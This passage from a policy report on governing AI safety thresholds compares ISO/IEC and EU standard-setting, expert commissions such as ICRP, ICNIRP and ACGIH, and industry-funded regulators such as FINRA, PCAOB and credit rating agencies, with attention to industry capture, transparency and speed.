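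Mueller and Yoo describe a related weakness in ordinary consensus rules. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, a body can still declare consensus after a genuine effort to resolve their concerns. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group. That would protect civil society but give developers the same protection, so a few leading AI companies could block any threshold they disliked.

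### Who takes part and who prevails

Even when anyone can join a committee, taking part requires time and money. Large companies employ full-time standards staff who follow every proposal and submit detailed ones of their own. Mueller and Yoo take this observation from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who surveyed companies in several industries in the United States and Europe for their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011).

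Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies about their experience of international standard-setting. They found that money and technical skill helped but did not guarantee influence. Companies did better if they heard about a proposal early and could work through a well-organised national system. This favoured European companies over American ones, because European countries usually have one central standards organisation, while the United States has hundreds of competing ones. The surveys relied on companies' own accounts and predate today's AI committees. Still, timing probably matters at least as much for an AI threshold. Once a working group has decided to measure training compute, someone who joins at the enquiry stage can argue about the number but will struggle to replace compute with a test of capability.

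ISO and the IEC make early participation hard for outsiders. Mueller and Yoo, who support private standards, criticise both bodies because independent experts and civil society groups usually have to go through a national organisation, which sets its own admission rules. Reading the finished standard is also expensive, since ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that it had identified 143 members of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. Outsiders cannot easily check the count because the committee does not publish its membership.

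Mueller and Yoo reply that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the businesses that use their models often want different things, so they can restrain one another. This is a good answer when the dispute is over which company's technology to adopt, but it is less reassuring for deciding how strict a safety limit should be, because all these companies may earn more if the limit is lenient.

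### The delayed European standards

JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards to support the AI Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). These standards cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or controlling a power network, but not the 10^25 FLOP threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

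IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline in autumn 2025 and set a new target of the end of 2026. In an online newsletter, Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, and the need to reach consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Existing international standards also did not cover everything the AI Act required.

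In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before a public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the committee would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, so even a good objection from the public might not change the text before companies began to use it. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

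The first standard, EN 18286, describes how an organisation should manage the quality of its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Adoption came 38 months after the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, took part from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

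The EU also postponed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The duties for high-risk uses moved by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and toys, by 12 months to August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". But companies had also lobbied for a postponement, and some companies subject to the rules had staff on the committee writing the standards. Smith's reasons are enough to explain the delay without deliberate stalling. Still, when a law cannot work until a committee finishes,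 any member who dislikes the law has a reason not to hurry.

It is also hard to establish who answers for the committee's work. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies, and that the Commission was not responsible for the content of their standards or how they produced them. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission later said that JTC 21's minutes and list of participants were shared only with participants, citing data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing the minutes.

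The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered the complaint significant because the finished standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's highest court had already found an overriding public interest in access to such standards (Euronews, 2024), but a finished standard does not show who argued for which clause. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An ombudsman can only recommend such a change.

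### The code for general-purpose models

The EU used a faster method, a code of practice, for the models covered by its compute threshold. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led four working groups and wrote the text.

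Participants could comment on three drafts, but they did not vote, and the chairs decided what to change. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. The work took a little over nine months, roughly a quarter of the time JTC 21 took to produce its first standard after the Commission's request.

Much of the criticism was about access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, complained that the big developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings where they could vote for one another's questions. The chairs had good reason to speak to the developers, who knew their models best and would have to apply the code. Publishing the workshop minutes would have let other participants correct a misleading claim or explain how a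 change would affect them.

The companies had special access, but not all of them accepted the whole code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires developers to define risk levels for their own models and explain when they consider a risk acceptable. The chairs worked quickly partly because they did not have to set a common limit and left the most contested value judgment, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies.

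### Revising a threshold within months

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards bodies can keep up with AI better than regulators can. Standards bodies can start work without new legal powers, and many of their participants see technical changes coming because they are making them. Mueller and Yoo's main example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reportedly matched leading Western models with much less training compute. It appeared a few months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a compute threshold.

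Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that moving quickly can undermine a standards body's legitimacy. Majority voting settles disputes faster than seeking consensus, but it can leave the minority feeling ignored. Short comment periods tend to exclude groups with few staff. Yet beyond a certain size, extra participants make agreement harder without adding much legitimacy. Mueller and Yoo think that standards bodies can manage these conflicts through careful design, and that private bodies have more freedom than regulators to experiment.

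JTC 21's record gives little support to the claim that standards committees work faster than legislatures. The EU took about 40 months to get the AI Act from the Commission's first proposal to entry into force, and JTC 21 took almost as long to produce its first standard. The tasks were different, and the law was still changing when JTC 21 started work. But a private committee with hundreds of interests to reconcile may be no faster than a parliament. The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold, with its objection period of three to six months, could well be a faster way to change that one number than either.

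An ISO/IEC revision can skip the new proposal vote, but by default it still takes 26 weeks: 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and 6 for the final vote. Writing the text and answering comments take additional time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by about 42% in those 26 weeks. Voting would take only 12 weeks if the committee skipped the committee draft and the enquiry led to no technical changes, but an enquiry on a disputed AI threshold would almost certainly lead to technical changes.

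ISO and the IEC offer a faster kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification, for urgent needs. It requires a single eight-week vote and a simple majority of the participating members who vote, and it lasts at most six years. A committee can also use this route to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might one day submit its rules this way. If a majority of the committee approved them, a text written mainly by three companies could carry the ISO name, and world trade rules give countries reasons to use international standards.

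A definition can also avoid outdated numbers by using none. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than a fixed amount of compute, because the frontier keeps moving. Such a definition works well in a report, but if it triggered legal duties, someone would have to decide whether it applied to each model.

A better option for thresholds may be what ISO and the IEC call a maintenance agency, a small group that updates a standard that needs frequent changes. ISO keeps its list of country codes current this way. The board that oversees the technical committees appoints the agency's members and must specifically authorise any power to amend the standard. For AI, a full committee could work more slowly to agree on how to count training compute, what evidence would justify a change, and how far the agency could move the threshold.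 Elected officials would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The agency could then raise or lower the threshold within weeks if a new training method made it misleading.

Country codes can cause political disputes, but an AI threshold could affect people's safety and the value of whole companies, so the agency would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules and would have to publish its reasons. Each change could also take effect at once but expire after a year unless the full committee approved it. That would give the committee time for 26 weeks of comment and voting, and about as long again to deal with objections.

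## Self-appointed expert commissions that set safety limits

An ISO/IEC standard needs votes from many countries, but some widely used safety limits began as numbers published by a small private panel of scientists. Governments then wrote those numbers into law or official guidance. Three such panels have worked for decades, one each on ionising radiation (such as X-rays), radio waves and chemicals in workplace air. They are the closest real examples of the self-appointed AI committee imagined earlier.

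### The ICRP and radiation doses

The International Congress of Radiology created what is now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1928, when doctors who worked with X-rays were developing burns and cancers. Its main limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, not counting natural background radiation and medical treatment. A millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are. For workers, ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years.

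Under the *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016), at most 13 trustees run ICRP and appoint every new trustee. They are also its only voting members, so nobody else can vote them out or amend the constitution. Trustees must leave any discussion in which a personal interest might conflict with their duty to ICRP. ICRP says the same people form its Main Commission, which must approve every report.

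Outsiders have a limited role in ICRP's work. ICRP ran a nomination process before its elections for the term that began in 2025, and five people joined the Main Commission for the first time. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers or countries. ICRP also publishes drafts for comment, and did so twice before completing its current general recommendations in 2007.

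From 2016 to 2020, ICRP received 79% of its regular income from voluntary contributions and 21% from publication sales. The donors are organisations with an interest in radiological protection, and they must accept that they cannot influence the work programme or the choice of members. The rule is sensible, but a donor who dislikes a recommendation can still stop giving.

No country has to follow ICRP, which leaves regulation to national authorities. *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization among the users of ICRP's recommendations. The IAEA builds them into its own safety standards, the EU turns them into directives, and national governments pass the laws. Some governments depart from the recommended limits. The United States, for example, still allows workers a dose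 of 50 millisieverts in a year.

### ICNIRP and radio waves

The International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies, set up the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) in 1992. ICNIRP deals with radiation that has too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms, such as the radio waves that phones and masts emit. According to its *Commission* page, ICNIRP has a chair, a vice-chair and up to 12 other members. Sitting members, the association, its member societies and public bodies can nominate candidates, from whom the commission elects new members. Members declare their personal interests, and ICNIRP publishes the declarations.

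GSMA's *EMF Exposure Guidelines* (2020) states that no ICNIRP member works for industry and that public institutions fund ICNIRP. GSMA is not a neutral source, because it represents mobile phone operators, which benefit if people trust the limits. ICNIRP consulted the public on a draft before issuing its current guidelines in 2020.

Lawmakers have used ICNIRP's exposure limits in several ways. The EU's member states used them in a non-binding recommendation on public exposure in 1999, and a 2013 directive made similar limits on workers' exposure compulsory. Germany put limits for the public into law, while Italy and Switzerland adopted stricter ones for some sources.

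### From heating to a limit

Radio waves warm the body. ICNIRP measures the power a person absorbs in watts per kilogram of body weight, and looks for the level that would raise the temperature deep inside the body by 1 °C. In ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020), the calculation for the whole body runs as follows:

workers: 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 watts per kilogram

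public: 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 watts per kilogram

A 70-kilogram person would absorb 280 watts at the starting level, 28 at the workers' limit and 5.6 at the public limit. Exposure at the public limit would add about 8% to the roughly 70 watts of heat a resting body produces.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 6 watts per kilogram for an hour warms an adult by 1 °C | Measurement and computer models |
| Treat 1 °C as the point where harm may begin | Judgment, informed by medicine |
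| Start from 4 instead of 6 | Judgment about limited data |
| Divide by 10 for workers | Judgment about uncertainty and differences between people |
| Divide by 50 for the public | Judgment about who needs more protection |

Only the starting measurement comes from the laboratory, though ICNIRP has reasons for the other steps. The public includes children and people who are ill, and most people do not know how much they are absorbing or how to reduce it. But no experiment could show that 50 is the right divisor. If the commission had chosen 100, the public limit would be 0.04, and the same measurements would support it equally well.

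ICNIRP also had to decide which effects to protect people against, and it chose those it considers scientifically substantiated. For radio waves, that mainly means heating. In 2011 WHO's cancer agency classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic, but ICNIRP did not consider the evidence strong enough to base a limit on. Deciding how strong the evidence must be before a limit changes is partly a value judgment.

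### The charge that members choose like-minded successors

In 2020 two members of the European Parliament, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, published a report describing ICNIRP as a closed circle of like-minded scientists. They argued that its members believe heating is the only proven harm and choose new colleagues who agree.

The range of views on a self-renewing body can narrow in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose 13 members are split 8 to 5 on how to treat weak evidence. Three of the eight and two of the five retire, and the majority fills all five places with people whose judgment it respects, who tend to share its view. The split is now 10 to 3. If four of the ten and one of the three then retire and are replaced in the same way, the split becomes 11 to 2. The members could then sincerely report that they have almost reached a scientific consensus.

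ICNIRP's rules allow outside bodies to nominate candidates, require members to be experts in relevant sciences, and make members' declarations of interest public. These rules address concerns about hidden payments better than concerns about shared opinions. A scientist with no industry income may still have firm views about which studies to trust, and outside nominations achieve little if the sitting members always prefer other candidates.

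Other bodies have mostly reviewed the limits rather than the elections. In 2020 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised its government to use ICNIRP's new guidelines. It also advised keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, because it could not rule out harm below the limits. Eric van Rongen, who chaired ICNIRP until that year, worked for the council, so the two bodies were not fully separate. In 2023 an EU scientific committee reported finding no moderate or strong evidence of harm below the EU's existing limits, and supported updating them in line with ICNIRP's guidelines.

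A 2025 review for WHO by Mevissen and colleagues was less favourable to ICNIRP. It found high-certainty evidence that radio waves increased two kinds of tumour in male rats, although what this means for people at everyday exposures remains uncertain. On balance, these reviews support the present limits, but they do not show that ICNIRP's members would quickly notice if a limit were wrong. The field is also so small that reviewers often know the people whose work they review.

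### The ACGIH and workplace chemicals

US health officials founded what became the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) in 1938. Despite its name, it is a private organisation with no formal ties to government. It publishes threshold limit values, which its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines as concentrations of chemicals in air to which "nearly all workers" can be exposed throughout a working life without harm to their health. The definition involves a value judgment, because someone must decide how many workers "nearly all" may leave out.

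ACGIH's board appoints the committee members, who are volunteers. The organisation announces proposed changes so that others can comment. It earns money from membership fees and publications. In the mid-1980s the committee that wrote the chemical limits had about $30,000 a year, most of which it spent on travel to meetings.

Even so, almost all of ACGIH's 1968 list became U.S. law after Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and gave it a one-time chance to adopt existing standards quickly. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden also drew on ACGIH's limits. *The role of threshold limit values in U.S. air pollution policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) examines their use in policy on air outside workplaces. In a statement that OSHA reproduces in *Permissible Exposure Limits*, ACGIH says that it does not develop its limits as legal standards.

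### Company data and company drafters

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) investigated where the limits came from. They read ACGIH's published justification for every chemical on its 1986 list and noted where it relied on unpublished material from companies. If the text named only a person, they looked for that person's employer in old directories or telephoned retired committee members. They also searched surviving government files and used letters in which New Jersey's health department had asked companies for the missing documents.

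Unpublished company material had been important in setting limits for 104 of just under 600 substances, and it was the only evidence for 15 of those. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of the material, and a former chairman admitted that some of it had come by telephone.

Employees of chemical companies also sat with the committee as consultants. According to minutes from the 1970s, a Dow toxicologist was mainly responsible for drafting limits on many Dow products, and a DuPont employee did the same for DuPont's. ACGIH had no rule against this and did not require members to disclose consulting income.

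In the mid-1960s the committee proposed lowering the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 50. After meeting company representatives, it postponed the change at the suggestion of Theodore Torkelson, a Dow toxicologist whose own published animal tests had supported 50. The limit fell to 200 in 1971. Three years later the public learned that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA set a limit of 1. ACGIH lowered its limit to 5 in 1977. According to *Vinyl Chloride*, another Dow toxicologist had warned a rival manufacturer in 1959 that long exposure to 500 parts per million would cause "rather appreciable injury", and had asked it to keep the opinion confidential.

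In January 1968 the committee announced that it might lower its limits for two lead compounds that refiners added to petrol. A DuPont employee sent it reassuring figures dated 1 April. The committee met on 2 and 3 April and decided to raise one limit by a third and double the other. Castleman and Ziem found no written copy of the figures.

Their count depended on their judgment of which material was important, and they expected other experts to produce slightly different lists. Reliance on company data also does not prove that a limit was wrong. Before 1971 hardly anyone in the United States except the companies could measure exposure inside factories, and the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, complained that companies shared too little. His committee could get evidence only from the firms its limits would restrict, and it had neither the money nor the legal power to check what they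 sent.

### Comparing the limits with workers' health

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested whether people exposed at or below ACGIH's limits stayed healthy. They went back to the studies of workers and volunteers that ACGIH had cited and discarded any that did not give a reliable measure of exposure, the number of people exposed and the number affected. This left data on 70 substances from the 1976 edition of ACGIH's justifications and 29 from the 1986 edition.

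| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| People affected | 464 (17%) | 463 (14%) |
| Link between limits and exposures found in industry or tests | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Link between exposure relative to the limit and share of people affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |

The links are squared correlations, which range from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). In the 1976 data, exposure further above a limit made almost no difference to how many people were affected, though it should have affected clearly more if the limits had followed health effects closely. The limits followed the exposures reported in the studies much more closely. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits mainly reflected what industry was already achieving.

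In a separate check, they compared ACGIH's reasons with the original studies for 28 substances. For 21 of these, the studies had reported ill effects at exposures below the limit. ACGIH's limit for chlorine dioxide, for instance, was supposed to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but one of the cited studies had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to lower concentrations.

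The percentages are hard to interpret because "affected" covers everything from a sore nose to signs of nerve damage, and half of the groups in the 1976 data had about ten people or fewer. Without one group of 1,182 workers, of whom only 4% were affected, the 1976 figure would rise to 27%. The link between limits and exposures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because factories tend to control very poisonous chemicals more tightly, and limits based purely on medical evidence would be low for those chemicals too. The comparison of 28 substances avoids this problem and is harder for ACGIH to explain.

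### ACGIH's reply and later reforms

ACGIH replied that the full committee approved every limit and took collective responsibility. It had also pointed out that the industry consultants did not officially vote. But a vote gives little protection if the other members have no time to check a colleague's draft. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, noted that a single meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances. Stokinger went further, claiming that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm at exposures within the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had kept lowering the limits.

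ACGIH published operating procedures for the committee in 1989. From 1991 it issued new justifications that cited only published research. Castleman and Ziem criticized this effort because, for 85% of the substances whose justifications ACGIH revised that year, nobody had re-examined the limit itself in the previous five years. Removing the citations to unpublished research had also made the companies' influence harder to see. Rappaport's 1993 assessment was more favorable and credited ACGIH with formal procedures against conflicts of interest.

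ACGIH's rules are stricter now. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers apparent conflicts as well as real ones, and the test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt a member's impartiality. ACGIH considers possible bias when it selects members and again during their terms. Its *Operations Manual* (2021) directs the chemicals committee to use peer-reviewed research whenever possible. According to ACGIH's *Committees* page, members may not discuss limits under development with stakeholders. This makes private lobbying harder, but it also prevents members from explaining to workers why a limit is about to change.

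ACGIH's newer limits are not always lenient. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* criticises it for recommending a much lower limit for that gas than two European committees did, although all three reviewed nearly the same studies. According to the commentary, ACGIH's published reasons do not clearly explain the difference. Better conflict-of-interest rules may have reduced the companies' influence without making the committee's reasoning much easier to follow.

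### Why governments used the limits anyway

Governments needed exposure limits and had few of their own. A regulator must study the evidence, publish a proposal, answer objections and defend the result in court, while a private committee can simply publish a revised list. RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, a campaign newsletter, reports that OSHA issued only 12 new limits in about 20 years. Over the same period, ACGIH tightened 234 limits and added 168 for substances that OSHA did not cover.

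OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 by adopting about 350 of ACGIH's limits in a single rule. It left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute had recommended limits, solely because ACGIH had none. A court overturned the rule in 1992. Many of the limits OSHA enforces today still come from the 1968 list, which the government adopted to save time but could not update as fast as ACGIH revised its own limits.

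Common limits have other advantages. A phone maker can design for many markets at once, and a nuclear worker who moves abroad can carry a dose record that the next employer understands. Companies also gained a defence in court, because if a worker fell ill, the manufacturer could say that exposure had stayed within a limit that experts considered safe. The main US chemical industry association supported OSHA's 1989 rule, although other companies challenged it.

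A government that adopts a private limit can supply some of the accountability that the private body lacks, if officials examine the limit and are free to reject it. Officials who copy hundreds of limits at once have little opportunity to do either. Norway was more open about the choice involved in setting a limit. According to Castleman and Ziem, its authorities treated reviewing the evidence as ideally a scientific task and setting the number as a political one. Castleman and Ziem wanted the people exposed to the chemicals to have a substantial part in that decision.

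### Where the comparison with AI fails

These commissions could work slowly. ICRP issued general recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007, and ICNIRP took 22 years to replace its 1998 limits for radio waves. *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde* records that ACGIH's formaldehyde limit fell from 10 parts per million in 1946 to 0.3 in 1992. Only knowledge about the chemical had changed, whereas those who set AI thresholds must also account for changes in the hazard itself, because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not.

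ICRP also has much more evidence to work from than a body setting AI limits. Researchers have followed more than 80,000 survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan since 1950, and a badge can record a worker's radiation dose. ICRP still has to assume how risk falls at doses too low for studies to detect, but it bases that assumption on extensive data about observed harm. AI has no such record, and no instrument measures how much danger a model adds.

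Lenient chemical limits were corrected partly because doctors counted the workers who became ill. Each mistake harmed a limited number of people before someone noticed. If an AI threshold is meant to prevent mass deaths, the people who set it cannot wait for deaths to show that it is too lenient.

Most members of ICRP and ICNIRP have come from universities, hospitals and public agencies, and did not build the equipment whose risks they judged. An AI commission would probably depend much more on the developers for expertise and access, which would make it more like ACGIH in the 1970s than ICRP. If it let a company's staff draft the capability threshold for that company's own model, using tests nobody else could see, it would repeat the arrangement that Castleman and Ziem found at Dow and DuPont. A government could reduce that danger by giving the commission its own testers and a legal right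 to examine unreleased models, neither of which ACGIH had for chemicals.

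## Industry-funded regulators under public supervision

ACGIH had little money and no right to enter factories. An industry can fund a much stronger regulator if the law requires companies to pay and a public authority supervises it. Demis Hassabis based his plan for an AI review body on a regulator of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The three companies now planning a Standards Authority would reportedly fund it but not have a public supervisor, which is the source of most of FINRA's power.

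### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company that regulates about 3,200 US brokerage firms. A 1938 law allows an association of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, and to enforce rules on its members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association, and in practice FINRA is the only one available. A firm that FINRA expels usually has to give up its brokerage business.

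FINRA spends well over $1 billion a year, most of it from members' fees. It charges firms according to their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and the volume of their trades. It keeps the fines it imposes, but its policy is to spend them on special projects so that it does not rely on fines to cover its running costs.

The by-laws allow between 16 and 25 governors, and recent boards have had a little over 20. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, while the sitting board appoints the public governors from a list its nominating committee draws up. The board therefore partly chooses its own members, as ICNIRP does, and industry governors help choose who represents the public.

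In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board loses sight of public priorities. On a board with 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, the industry governors would need only two more votes for a majority.

FINRA must send proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject a rule, but it can extend the process to about eight months. Some changes, including most fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, cancel its registration, or remove one of its governors for misconduct.

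When FINRA accuses a firm or broker of breaking a rule, the case goes to a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The accused can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Penalties range from a fine to a permanent ban. Some brokers have challenged this system as unconstitutional.

FINRA has made serious mistakes even under the SEC's supervision. In 2009 a committee of its board found that it had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. The SEC had also failed to stop him.

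| Part | FINRA | AI body without government oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | Agreement among companies |
| Membership | Necessary to stay in business | Companies can refuse or leave |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Contributions that companies can stop |
| Board | Public majority, under by-laws the SEC reviews | Whatever the founders choose |
| Rules | Subject to SEC review | Final once the body adopts them |
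| Penalties | Fines, bans and expulsion | Criticism or loss of membership |
| Appeal | Internal council, SEC, courts | Whatever the charter provides |

The founding companies could supply some of the missing parts themselves. They could promise a board with an outside majority, create an appeal panel and set aside money they cannot take back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

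A private charter cannot force a rival to join or to pay a fine. The White House accord does not solve this problem because it designates no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the SEC would oversee the AI body. Fortune calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but this overlooks the federal regulators of futures trading and electricity, which supervise industry-funded bodies under their own laws. The SEC's authority covers securities, so Congress would have to pass a new law before the SEC could compel AI developers to do anything.

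### Two bodies that keep their funders at a distance

After the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, and larger companies pay more. The SEC appoints its five full-time members and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two members must be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority.

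The levy prevents audit firms from cutting off their inspector's funding, but it does not make them independent of their clients, since each company still chooses and pays its auditor. If Congress copied the PCAOB for AI and changed nothing else, the new body would inspect auditors' work, but developers would still choose their auditors.

The International Accounting Standards Board writes the financial reporting rules that companies in many countries follow. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how it became independent. Accounting bodies founded its predecessor in 1973 and ran it as "a club", and the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members of a new board gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities,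 including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments.

The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who then appoint the accounting board, so its control over who sits on the accounting board is less direct than the veto Gadinis describes. The foundation cannot impose a levy and relies partly on contributions from large accounting firms, so its separation from the profession is incomplete.

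| | PCAOB | International accounting board |
|---|---|---|
| Main income | Compulsory levy | Contributions and sales of publications |
| Who appoints the board | SEC | Trustees, whom public authorities approve |
| Who approves its rules | SEC | The board itself, though countries choose whether to adopt them |
| Who enforces them | PCAOB, by inspecting and punishing audit firms | National regulators |

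Both bodies have come under heavy pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate, whose adviser on procedure ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. A month later the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then approved a PCAOB budget of about $362 million for 2026, roughly 9% less than the year before. It also appointed a new chair, Jim Logothetis, who was still in office in September (Hood 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The levy had protected the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but not from the officials who control its budget and appointments.

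The accounting board came under political pressure during the financial crisis of October 2008. Its rules made banks report many of their assets at market prices, which were collapsing. European governments wanted their banks to be able to reclassify some of these assets, as American banks could, and the European Commission prepared to override the rule in EU law. The board gave way within days. The trustees suspended the usual public consultation, and the board let banks backdate reclassifications to July. By reclassifying assets, Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million in losses that quarter, enough to report a profit.

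The monitoring board did not exist yet, and might not have helped anyway, since the European Commission is one of its members. A body that sets AI thresholds could face similar pressure if a limit threatened a country's leading developer. Hasty changes would be harder to push through if any relaxation made without consultation expired after a few months.

### Credit ratings and the company that pays

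Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the early 1970s the largest agencies began charging the companies and banks that issue the bonds. According to Kalkar and colleagues, if one agency refused to give a bank's securities backed by home loans the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. Nobody had to offer a bribe, because analysts knew that a strict grade could cost their employer the fee.

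Jiang, Stanford and Xie tested in a 2012 study how charging bond issuers for ratings affects the grades they receive. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, four years before its rival S&P. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher grades on average than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. This is strong evidence that charging issuers raised grades, because differences between the bonds cannot explain the result.

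The official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but an honest misjudgment of the housing market could have produced many of these errors.

Griffin and Tang (2012) offer better evidence of inflated credit ratings. They studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices of differing risk, and found that a leading credit rating agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. The bundles with the largest adjustments were later downgraded most severely. A faulty model alone would not explain why the agency departed from it so often in the issuers' favour.

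AI evaluators might face stronger pressure from their clients than the rating agencies did. In the crisis, ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better than ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both. One likely reason is that an agency had thousands of corporate clients, so losing one mattered little, whereas a small number of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals. An evaluator of the most capable AI models would have even fewer clients. A lenient AI evaluation might also go unnoticed for years, whereas a generous bond rating is eventually exposed by defaults.

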